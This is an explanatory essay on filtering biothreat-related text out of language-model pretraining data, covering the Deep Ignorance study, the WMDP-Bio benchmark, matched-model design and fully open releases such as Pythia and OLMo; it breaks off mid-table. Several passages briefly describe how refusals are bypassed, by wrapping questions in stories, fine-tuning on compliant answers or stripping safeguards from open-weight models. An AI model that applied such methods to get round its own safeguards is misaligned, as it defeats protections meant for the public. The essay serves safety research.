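# Why experiments on filtered pretraining data need open training data, code and checkpoints, and whether rules for frontier models would reach them

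## Background: where a language model's knowledge comes from and how it can be kept out

Data filtering means removing documents on a chosen subject from a language model's training text. Researchers use it to produce models that lack dangerous knowledge, most often knowledge related to biological weapons, and compare these with models trained on the full text. Language models get almost all their knowledge of the world from their training text, so removing documents beforehand should leave a gap in what they know. Because a finished model already has its knowledge, the comparison requires training a model from the beginning, which takes data, code and a good deal of computing power.

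### The stages of training

A language model predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. This calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values, which are called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

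At the start, the model's weights are random and its predictions are worthless. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the model can write grammatical sentences. It also learns facts, because giving "Lima" a high probability after "the capital of Peru is" reduces its errors. No one enters these facts individually, and they are not stored in separate places where an engineer could look them up and delete them.

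This first and longest stage is pretraining. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models for *Deep Ignorance*, a filtering study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They pretrained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of English web text, or about 410 million documents. The program adjusted the weights once for every 4.2 million tokens, 119,209 times in all.

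Annealing, which many developers call midtraining, came next and covered another 50 billion tokens. Half of this was web text that the models had not yet processed, and the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia, and questions with answers. Annealing is short, but it matters a great deal for filtering because technical knowledge is concentrated in the sort of text that developers add at this stage. If they filtered only the pretraining data, a model could still learn that knowledge during annealing.

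After these two stages, a model mostly just continues text. If someone types a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its replies. Developers also teach it to refuse some requests at this stage. O'Brien and colleagues left out formal instruction training because they tested the model with single questions, which did not require a fluent chatbot.

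During a long run, the training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Engineers keep them in case the hardware fails, but researchers can also use a checkpoint to examine the model at that point in training, or to resume training from there with different text. O'Brien and colleagues released several from the end of pretraining so that others can study what annealing adds.

### Refusing and not knowing

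Suppose a developer wants a model that gives no information about snowdrops. The developer could train it on everything, including gardening manuals, and then use post-training to teach it to decline requests about snowdrops. Alternatively, the developer could remove every document that mentions snowdrops before pretraining and teach the model no refusals.

If a user asks when snowdrops bloom, the model with refusal training declines to answer. The filtered model answers, perhaps fluently, but its answer is a guess based on training text about other bulbs. Neither reply helps a gardener much, so the two methods can seem equally effective. But a user can get the flowering month from the refusing model by wrapping the question in a story or briefly training the model on examples of compliant answers, because the information is still in its weights. The filtered model's weights don't contain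 that information, so someone would have to train it on text about snowdrops or paste a page about them into the prompt.

EleutherAI argues in the blog post accompanying its paper *Deep Ignorance* that a model which does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be useful to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request.

It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or only fails to show it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning, a family of methods that try to erase knowledge from a model after training. After unlearning, their models answered hazardous questions at close to the rate of guessing. Since a model might hold knowledge that its answers do not reveal, they also trained a simple classifier to recover the right answers from the models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. Yet when they unlearned cybersecurity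 knowledge from another model and then trained that model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. The knowledge may have survived in some form that both tests missed, or the model may have learned it again from the new text. A model that never had the knowledge would help to decide between these explanations, because it would show how fast a model learns the material from scratch. Filtering the data before pretraining is the direct way to get such a model.

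### Why biology, and why open weights

Biology became the usual test case partly because developers worry about it. O'Brien and colleagues collect three statements from 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might, within a few months, reach the level at which it expects a model to give novices serious help. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make biological weapons. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. All three companies were describing risks they could not rule out, and none reported that a model had helped anyone build a weapon.

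Like the companies, government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI assistance as a credible possibility, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. But Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, said in 2026 that getting information out of a model is one small step, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it. Li and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those other barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around them. That seems a fair reason to measure models' knowledge, though it does not show that knowledge is what attackers lack.

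There are also more practical reasons for choosing biology. Li and colleagues argue that some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is useful mostly for attacks, so removing it from a model would do little harm to medicine. Cybersecurity knowledge, by contrast, helps defenders about as much as attackers. EleutherAI also picked biology partly because a public test already existed and other researchers were using it.

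Misuse is harder to stop when a model's weights are open. With a closed model, users send their text to the developer's computers, where the developer can inspect it, block it or cut off the account. In 2026, Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they do with it.

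The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the head of their paper, states that once the public can download a model's weights, no one can roll back all the existing copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same loss of control. Refusal training offers little help. Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from several capable open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a search term for models with their refusals removed. The listings are evidence that the modification is easy, but they are weak evidence of misuse, since plenty of people dislike refusals for innocent reasons.

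Whether developers should release weights is still disputed. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that open models strengthen defenders and let outsiders find and fix flaws. Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights might equally make safeguards harder to develop. In either case, the only technical protections a developer can still count on after release are those built into the weights, such as a gap in the model's knowledge.

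### WMDP-Bio, the standard test

To tell whether a filter worked, researchers need to measure the knowledge it should have kept out. They usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues, a consortium around the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published the benchmark in 2024 after spending more than $200,000 on it.

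WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions on topics such as the laboratory study of viruses, the viral carriers that doctors use in gene therapy, and the history of biological weapons. A sample question in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a public collection of model tests, asks which of four proteins might make a bacterium more harmful. The options include a human immune signal and enzymes from two moulds. In Li and colleagues' setup, software compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The model doesn't have to write an explanation, so even one without post-training can take the test.

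A public test of how to make a biological weapon would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about proxy knowledge, which comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Their scale runs from harmless textbook biology to instructions for a weapon, and the test samples the expert virology in between. Two more specialists checked every biology question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the benchmark against US export rules.

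The team removed 122 biology questions because of the checks and used them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks what it is meant to measure, though it comes from only two models and a short test.

Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent of the 1,273 questions right, or about 318. A guesser's score would fall between roughly 22.6 and 27.4 per cent about nineteen times out of twenty. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored about 82 per cent. A filtered model that scores near 25 per cent performs on this test as if it had not been trained on the subject.

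A model might score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing without knowing any virology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46 per cent. When they showed three other models the options without the questions, each still picked the right one more than half the time. The team removed the 405 questions that all three models had got right and kept the remaining 868 as a more robust version of the test. They also ran a variant in which the model never sees the options together, and the software checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

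Li and colleagues caution that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. This is a serious limitation when judging a model's danger, but it matters less in a filtering experiment, which tests whether removing certain text removed certain knowledge. The benchmark also comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology, which researchers can use as labelled examples for building a filter. The benchmark is still in use, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports WMDP-Bio scores for a new unlearning method.

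### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. A common approximation is

C = 6PD

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again.

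The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.86 billion parameters, to be more exact, and trained on 550 billion tokens over both stages:

C = 6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

O'Brien and colleagues measured more than this, about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for one complete run, mainly because their software saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them later. The formula is useful for estimates, but a real run can exceed its result by a third or more. The difference could matter for a model close to a legal limit, because laws on frontier models (the most capable of their time) usually identify them by training compute.

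Filtering experiments therefore raise the question of whether developers must publish their training data, code and checkpoints, as well as the weights, before outsiders can run such experiments. They also raise the legal question of whether rules for frontier models would apply to research models of this size, or to the data and tools needed to build them.

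## What "fully open" means: weights, data, code and checkpoints

A model that anyone can download usually comes as a file of weights with a short program to run them. Researchers can learn a great deal from these, but they can't remove a document from training data they don't have. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and settings used to train on it, and checkpoints saved at different points in training, and each of these additions makes a different kind of study possible.

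### What each component allows

With the weights, a researcher can question a model, examine its internal activity while it answers (probing), and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small collection of text. Researchers fine-tune models to test whether safeguards survive modification. None of this reveals where the model's knowledge came from. If an open-weight model answers virology questions well, its weights don't show whether it learned from textbooks, research papers or a leaked copy of the test.

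Training data here means the text itself, in a form that people can download and search. Researchers can then count how often a subject appears, look for leaked test questions, and remove documents before training another model. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) used the public corpus behind OLMo 3, a fully open model, to find out which kinds of text support social and scientific reasoning. The study sorted documents into 576 groups by topic and format and estimated how strongly each group influenced the model's answers. Making the model unlearn an influential topic, such as literature for social reasoning, then lowered its score on that type of reasoning more than a random baseline did. Riedl calls this partial validation. Training a new model without the literature documents would be a more direct test, but it would take far more compute.

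A corpus can also contain text that the model was never trained on. The Pile, the English collection behind the Pythia models, has 334 billion tokens, but training stopped after 300 billion, so about a tenth may have gone unused. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) therefore urge researchers to use a script that rebuilds every batch of text in its original order. Without it, someone might attribute something a model learned to a document that wasn't used in training.

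The code has to cover data preparation as well as training. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline for Dolma, the corpus of the first OLMo models. The pipeline selects documents by language, quality and content, removes duplicates, mixes the sources and splits the text into tokens. A biothreat filter would be one more step in such a pipeline. The team published its tools and kept the sources separate, so a researcher could inspect the 38.8 million scientific papers separately from the rest of the corpus. These papers supply only about 2 per cent of Dolma's 2.7 trillion tokens, but they are an obvious place to look for specialist virology.

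A rerun also needs the settings, such as the number of tokens per batch and how far each step may move the weights. Groeneveld and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on two clusters, one with AMD chips and one with Nvidia chips, to check that their code did not depend on one kind of hardware. After two trillion tokens, the runs performed almost identically. This is good evidence that a recipe can carry over to other machines, although the same team ran it both times.

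Researchers can use checkpoints to find when a model learned something. To restart training exactly from a checkpoint, they need the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer state is the training program's running averages of its recent adjustments to each weight, and a run resumed without it will not continue quite as the original would have. EleutherAI offers 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from annealing for its *Deep Ignorance* models, but according to the model card, the optimizer states are still being uploaded.

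Hardware can also make a checkpoint hard to reuse. A large run spreads the weights over many processors, and a checkpoint saved for one arrangement may not load easily on another. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints in which each saved piece carries its position in the whole model, so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of processors. Outsiders need this more than developers do, because outsiders rarely have access to the cluster used for the original run.

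### Pythia

EleutherAI and its collaborators released Pythia in 2023, when no other family of language models combined public data, a known training order and frequent checkpoints. Its 16 models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. All models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same text in the same order, over 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

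The team published 154 checkpoints for each model, while the best alternative in their comparison had 30. They saved one before training began, one every 1,000 steps, and ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to 512, because models change fastest at the start. They also put consistency ahead of performance, for example by using the same batch size for all models, although developers usually choose smaller batches for small models.

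Biderman and colleagues used this material for an early experiment on altered training text, testing whether the pronouns in a corpus affect a model's gender bias. They took four models back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens, or 7 per cent of training, before the end. They then resumed training on the same text the models had originally read from that point, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Comparing models trained on two different corpora would not have settled the question, because the corpora would have differed in many other ways. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried a longer intervention covering the last 21 per cent of training.

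Stereotyped answers became less common at every model size on a test of which pronoun a model links to an occupation. The largest retrained model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test also showed less bias, but its results fluctuated, and the team left open whether the models or the test caused this. General language performance barely changed.

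The researchers could attribute the change to the pronouns because nothing else differed. They also avoided a complete training run. But by the time the pronouns changed, the models had already trained on 93 per cent of their text in its original form. Restarting this late is acceptable for studying a tendency that later text can shift, but it would not produce a model that had never trained on text about biological weapons, because a restart can only leave out text that comes after the checkpoint. For biothreat filtering, a late checkpoint is mainly useful for testing a filter on the annealing data alone.

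In another Pythia experiment relevant to filtering, the researchers gave a model 32 tokens from its training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer can't expect to stop a model memorising a passage by putting it at the beginning or end of training.

The other experiment compared how often the corpus mentions something with how well models answer questions about it. From about training step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did better on subjects that came up more often, while smaller models mostly showed no such pattern. Filters always miss some documents, and this result means a large model might learn more from them than a small one would.

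Pythia is now dated, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This is a serious drawback for filtering research. Removing text can't lower the score of a model that would have been guessing anyway, so the test can't show what filtering did.

### OLMo

OLMo is a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Groeneveld and colleagues started it because companies were releasing capable models without the material needed to study them. Developers often published weights but not the pretraining data, and they rarely described the data in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the work. The team argued that this held back research on how training data affect a model's abilities and limitations.

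In November 2026, Ai2 repeated the argument that researchers often have only a model's final weights, without the checkpoints, data or code they would need to understand how it developed. Ai2 has an interest in this view because it received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure. Still, other researchers can easily test the argument by using the releases to try the same work with and without the extra material.

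| Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Released with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2024) | 1B and 7B | 2 to 2.5 trillion | Dolma corpus, data tools, training and evaluation code, logs, hundreds of checkpoints |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B and 32B | Up to 5 trillion (7B and 13B) or 6 trillion (32B) | Training data, code, recipes, evaluations, checkpoints |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 7B and 32B | About 5.9 trillion (7B) | Dolma 3 corpus, code, logs, checkpoints, technical report |
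| Olmicro (2026) | Five sizes, 275M to 2.7B | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | Training data, code, logs, evaluations, 1,707 checkpoints |

Ai2's *OLMo 2* presents the 32-billion-parameter version as the first fully open model to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. Until then, open research models had lagged so far behind commercial ones that findings about them might not apply to commercial models. In *Olmo 3*, on the next generation, Ai2 promised "the entire model flow", meaning the material from every stage of development. In March 2026, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a different internal design.

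Olmicro returns to small models and to Pythia's approach. All five sizes follow one recipe, and Ai2 suggests that researchers use the checkpoints to compare training methods from the same starting point. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, or roughly 900 processor-days compared with eight. A filtering experiment requires at least two training runs, so a university laboratory might manage one with the smallest model but not with the largest. Ai2 reports that even the smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, which avoids Pythia's problem on general tests. Specialist virology is harder, and a model of that size may have learned too little of it for filtering to make a visible difference.

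Ai2 is also preparing its code for much larger models. The version that Tao and colleagues describe handles mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. They ran it with models of 12.9 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters, on 16 to 512 processors. Even with the code, few outsiders could pay for the largest of these runs.

EleutherAI took the web text it filtered for *Deep Ignorance* from DCLM, a public collection, rather than from an OLMo corpus. But other researchers have altered OLMo's training text for different purposes. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a team from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on Dolma with two artificial tasks mixed in, comparing numbers and a kind of modular arithmetic. The tasks appeared at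 rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models reliably learned the tasks when examples were rare. In small models, later training on common material kept erasing what the model had learned from a rare example.

This experiment added text instead of removing it, but it too used a public corpus, training code and several runs that differed in one respect. It also strengthens the concern about leftover documents. A filter that works well on a small model might let through enough text to teach a larger one, although artificial arithmetic tasks are very different from virology.

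Even OLMo is not open in every respect. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces the datasets, models and other material that contributed, directly or indirectly, to several releases. It counts 181 such items for the base version of OLMo 3 and 409 for the version trained for conversation. Some of the text in a modern corpus is written by other language models, and models also help to select or grade text. Researchers can search and filter the finished text whatever its source, but rebuilding it from scratch is harder because it depends on older models whose training data may be undisclosed.

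### What researchers have done with public checkpoints

Two studies from 2026 show what researchers can learn from checkpoints. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues asked whether models acquire skills in a fixed order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combine simple ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They ran all 91 tasks on about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models and recorded when each model first passed a set accuracy on each task. The models came from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360, another open project.

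Models learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. They learned copying first, then simple facts about the world, then arithmetic with several steps. They usually learned combined tasks after the simple tasks they were made of. This consistency disappeared when the team measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed standard, so the finding depends partly on the definition of learning. Final weights could not have revealed the order, because they don't record when a model learned each skill.

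Checkpoints also have to be saved at the right points in training. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues examined when models learn the forms of words, such as plurals, and when their internal representations of the words settle. In Pythia, the first signs of learning word forms appeared before 100 million tokens, or fewer than 50 training steps. Pythia's regular checkpoints begin at step 1,000, so only the additional checkpoints saved before then capture this. The representations began to settle well after a billion tokens. OLMo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but the researchers could not see the start of it because Ai2 had not released the earliest checkpoints.

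*Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes six base models, some open-weight and some fully open. For Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which are open-weight, the researchers had only the versions from before and after post-training, so they could measure the overall change but couldn't tell at which stage it happened. They could follow the change step by step in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, which are fully open, because the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage.

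Published post-training data can narrow the search further. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, had traced unwanted behaviour in an OLMo model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

### Partial openness

Many releases fall between open weights and full openness. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, an example given by Groeneveld and colleagues, came with weights and a brief report. A researcher can fine-tune such a model on biology papers to see how much it improves, or try to remove knowledge from it. But no one outside the company can filter its pretraining data, or even be sure what text it was trained on, which makes a low score hard to explain.

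MPT, which MosaicML released in 2023, is a less clear-cut case. MosaicML published many details, including the proportions of the sources in the training data, but not the data itself. A researcher could collect text from similar sources, filter it and train a new model. But if that model knew less virology than MPT, the filter might not be the reason, because the two corpora would differ in many other ways. The researcher would have to train a second model on the unfiltered version of the new corpus, so MPT's published details would save only some planning. Falcon's developers released part of its pretraining data, but the same problem applies to the part they didn't release.

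A corpus can also stop being available. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues chose the Pile for Pythia partly because it was "freely and publicly available". One part of the Pile, Books3, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books, many under copyright. That August, the site hosting Books3 took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and other rights holders. Pythia's weights and checkpoints stayed online, so researchers could still examine how the models developed. But a newcomer who wanted to repeat the pronoun experiment exactly would have to find a complete copy of the corpus elsewhere and decide whether using it was lawful.

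Pythia therefore met the definition of a fully open model when it was released and meets it less well now, though the models themselves have not changed. Other projects face a similar risk. More than 80 per cent of Dolma's tokens come from web pages, and many of the authors hold copyright in those pages. EleutherAI and its partners responded in 2025 with the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Such a corpus is safer to share but leaves out much of the modern writing that commercial models are trained on.

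Concerns of this kind influenced the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must release the weights and the code for processing the data and training the model. The developer doesn't have to release the data, but must provide enough information about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The initiative reasoned that developers often can't lawfully share their data, for example when it includes medical records. Critics replied that nobody can properly study or reproduce a model without the text it learned from.

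The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* gives a stricter standard, with public code, weights and training data as the three essential criteria. OLMo 2 meets both standards, while a model with complete code and a thorough description of unreleased data could meet only the initiative's.

A substantially equivalent corpus may be good enough to train on for filtering research. But researchers who train a filtered model on it can't use the developer's released model as the unfiltered baseline, because the filter would not be the only difference between the two models.

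## Matched models: how an experiment isolates the effect of the removed text

A filtered model's test score does not reveal what the filter did. A model may do badly on virology questions because someone removed the virology from its training text, but also because it is small, trained only briefly or can't handle the format of the test. To separate these causes, researchers train another model in the same way on the unfiltered text and compare the two:

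effect of filtering = score of the unfiltered model − score of the filtered model

The subtraction isolates the effect of the removed text only if the models match in size, internal design, settings and amount of training. Any other difference between them also affects the result.

Scores that O'Brien and colleagues published for their own and other models show how large this error can be. One of their filtered models got 34 per cent on the 868-question version of WMDP-Bio and its unfiltered twin got 43 per cent, so filtering lowered the score by 9 percentage points. OLMo 2 7B, which is about the same size, got 58 per cent. Comparing the filtered model with OLMo 2 instead would give a gap of 24 points, 15 of which come from other differences between the two projects, including OLMo 2's much longer training.

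Companies can train matched models, but they rarely publish the comparison. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues note that some developers report filtering for safety, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but that none had described the method, the amount of text removed or the effect on what the model could do. The post suggests that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

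### Evo 2, a filtered model without a twin

Evo 2 is a genome model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, trained on DNA from across the living world, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

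They then tested whether the exclusions had weakened the model. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of eukaryotic viruses. The team also compared the probabilities that Evo 2 gives to mutated genes with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins work. The two were correlated for bacterial and human proteins, but not for proteins from viruses that infect humans. Brixi and colleagues call this "consistent with" the exclusions having the intended effect. A later commentary on biosecurity policy, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, states without qualification that removing the sequences weakened Evo 2 on both tests.

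That is probably right about the direction of the effect, since Evo 2 did well on the kinds of organism it trained on and badly on the kind it did not. But viral proteins may be hard for any model of this type. If an Evo 2 trained on every genome would also have predicted them poorly, the filter had little effect on this ability.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They discuss an experiment in which other researchers trained Evo 2 further on the excluded viral genomes. Some of its abilities improved, but without knowing how Evo 2 would have performed unfiltered, nobody can tell whether the extra training restored all of the ability lost to filtering or only a small part.

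Outsiders could in principle train the missing matched model, because the Evo 2 team released the weights, code and training data. They would have to add the viral genomes and pay to repeat the run. The 6PD formula, which is only a rough guide for a model with Evo 2's unusual design, gives about 10²³ FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter version and about 2.2 × 10²⁴ for the 40-billion-parameter version. These are, respectively, more than four times and almost a hundred times the same estimate for a *Deep Ignorance* model.

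Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained new pairs of smaller models instead. They used the design of ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. At each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained one model on all the proteins in a public database and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They trained every model for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens.

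In models with 3 billion parameters, removing the viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. The drop was 0.068 in models with 650 million parameters and was not statistically significant in smaller ones.

Comparison with the unfiltered twins also showed that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. A researcher who had only the filtered models might have concluded from their gain that the filter was failing as they grew. Because the effect of filtering can change with size, a measurement at one size may be a poor guide to another. This also applies to the results for language models below.

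Averages can be similarly misleading. Most of the drop in correlation at 3 billion parameters came from one family, the retroviruses, where it fell by 0.342. It fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, although the filter had removed those proteins too. If the filtered model does badly on an influenza protein, the unfiltered model will probably do about as badly.

### How *Deep Ignorance* matched its models

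O'Brien and colleagues applied the same logic to language models in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. All their models share the design of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version and went through the same two training stages. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the models have identical settings and differ only in the text the filters removed, which "allows practitioners to make causal claims" about filtering.

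The unfiltered model had to be able to answer some virology questions, or the experiment could not have shown an effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained it until it scored above 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their computing budget to train filtered versions. To raise the unfiltered model's score, they also put more scientific text into the annealing data than OLMo 2's developers had. These choices make an effect easier to detect, but they also make the models weaker than others of their size, as the comparison with OLMo 2 shows.

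Filtering shortens a corpus, so a filtered model trained on its text only once would get less training than the matching unfiltered model. The team therefore let the filtered models repeat a little of their text until they also reached 550 billion tokens. In one version of the annealing data, they replaced the removed documents with others on related subjects that had passed the filter. Without this replacement, a lower virology score might have partly reflected a general shortage of scientific text. Strictly speaking, then, the experiment compares models trained on the removed text with models trained on other text in its place.

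The team trained only one model for each filter setting. Two models trained on identical text can score slightly differently if they start from different random weights, and a single matched pair cannot show how large such differences are. However, the team trained several filtered models, and a chance result in one would be unlikely to recur in all of them.

### How the filter works

The filter has to sort more than 400 million documents in pretraining alone, and running a large language model on each would be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore search for keywords first and then run a small classifier on the documents the search flags.

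The team built the keyword list from the scientific papers that come with WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing from 15,231 papers that contain biothreat proxy knowledge, then checked each term individually for relevance to biological risk. The team also compared how often each term occurred in these papers and in general biology papers, and dropped terms that were too common in the latter. This left 6,178 terms. The software flags any document that contains at least two of them.

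On a test set of labelled documents, the keyword search found 98 per cent of those with proxy knowledge. It missed so few because it flags too broadly, which means it also removes many harmless documents. When the test set included web pages, fewer than half of the flagged documents contained proxy knowledge.

The classifier keeps some of the harmless documents from being removed. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, which is small enough to run with little compute and can process about 8,000 tokens at a time. Longer documents are split into pieces, and the whole document is removed if the classifier flags any piece. The team trained it on 198,184 examples. The labelled papers were all academic, so a classifier trained only on them might have missed the same facts in a news article or a lecture. The team therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams,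 and added about 75,000 web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled.

The classifier gives each piece of text a probability that it contains proxy knowledge. The team set the cut-off at 0.0105, so they removed a document if any part of it had a probability of about 1 per cent or more. They preferred to lose harmless text rather than let proxy knowledge through.

The paper concentrates on two filter settings:

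- The strong filter uses only the keyword search, and removes every flagged document in both stages of training. This took out 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents.
- The weak filter treats the pretraining text in exactly the same way. In annealing it adds the classifier, which reduces the share of documents removed to 4.96 per cent.

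The two settings therefore differ only in the last 50 billion tokens, and the weak filter is still a severe one.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training corpus, because that would have required people to label a very large sample, but they read some of the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data. Many were papers on virology or medicine. Others included a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new Covid variant, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020, and a programmer's question about how to stop competitors from copying software. Most of the removed posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

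The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing everything the filter caught, including harmless text about basketball. A stricter design would add a model trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen documents, but the published set has no such model. Such a model probably would not change the main result, since there is no obvious reason why losing random web pages would reduce knowledge of virology in particular. It would be more useful for explaining small changes in general knowledge, which might come from the loss of harmless text.

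#### What filtering costs

Building the complete filter and running the classifier in both stages took 0.83 per cent as many arithmetic operations as training one model. The weak filter, which runs the classifier only on the annealing data, took 0.61 per cent. About half of the complete filter's computation went on generating the rewritten papers used to train the classifier, and less than a third went on running the classifier.

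Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time than in operations. The complete filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours. Training one model took 15,632 processor-hours, so filtering added nearly a fifth. The count of operations leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and the small classifier may have used the H100s less efficiently than training does. Still, a laboratory has to filter a corpus only once and can then train any number of models on it.

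### Where the parts came from

Ai2 builds OLMo's corpus, code and models largely within one organisation. O'Brien and colleagues instead assembled their training stack from parts that other groups had published and a few commercial services.

| Part of the stack | What the team used |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | DCLM, a public web collection, in a version from which the company Zyphra had removed duplicates |
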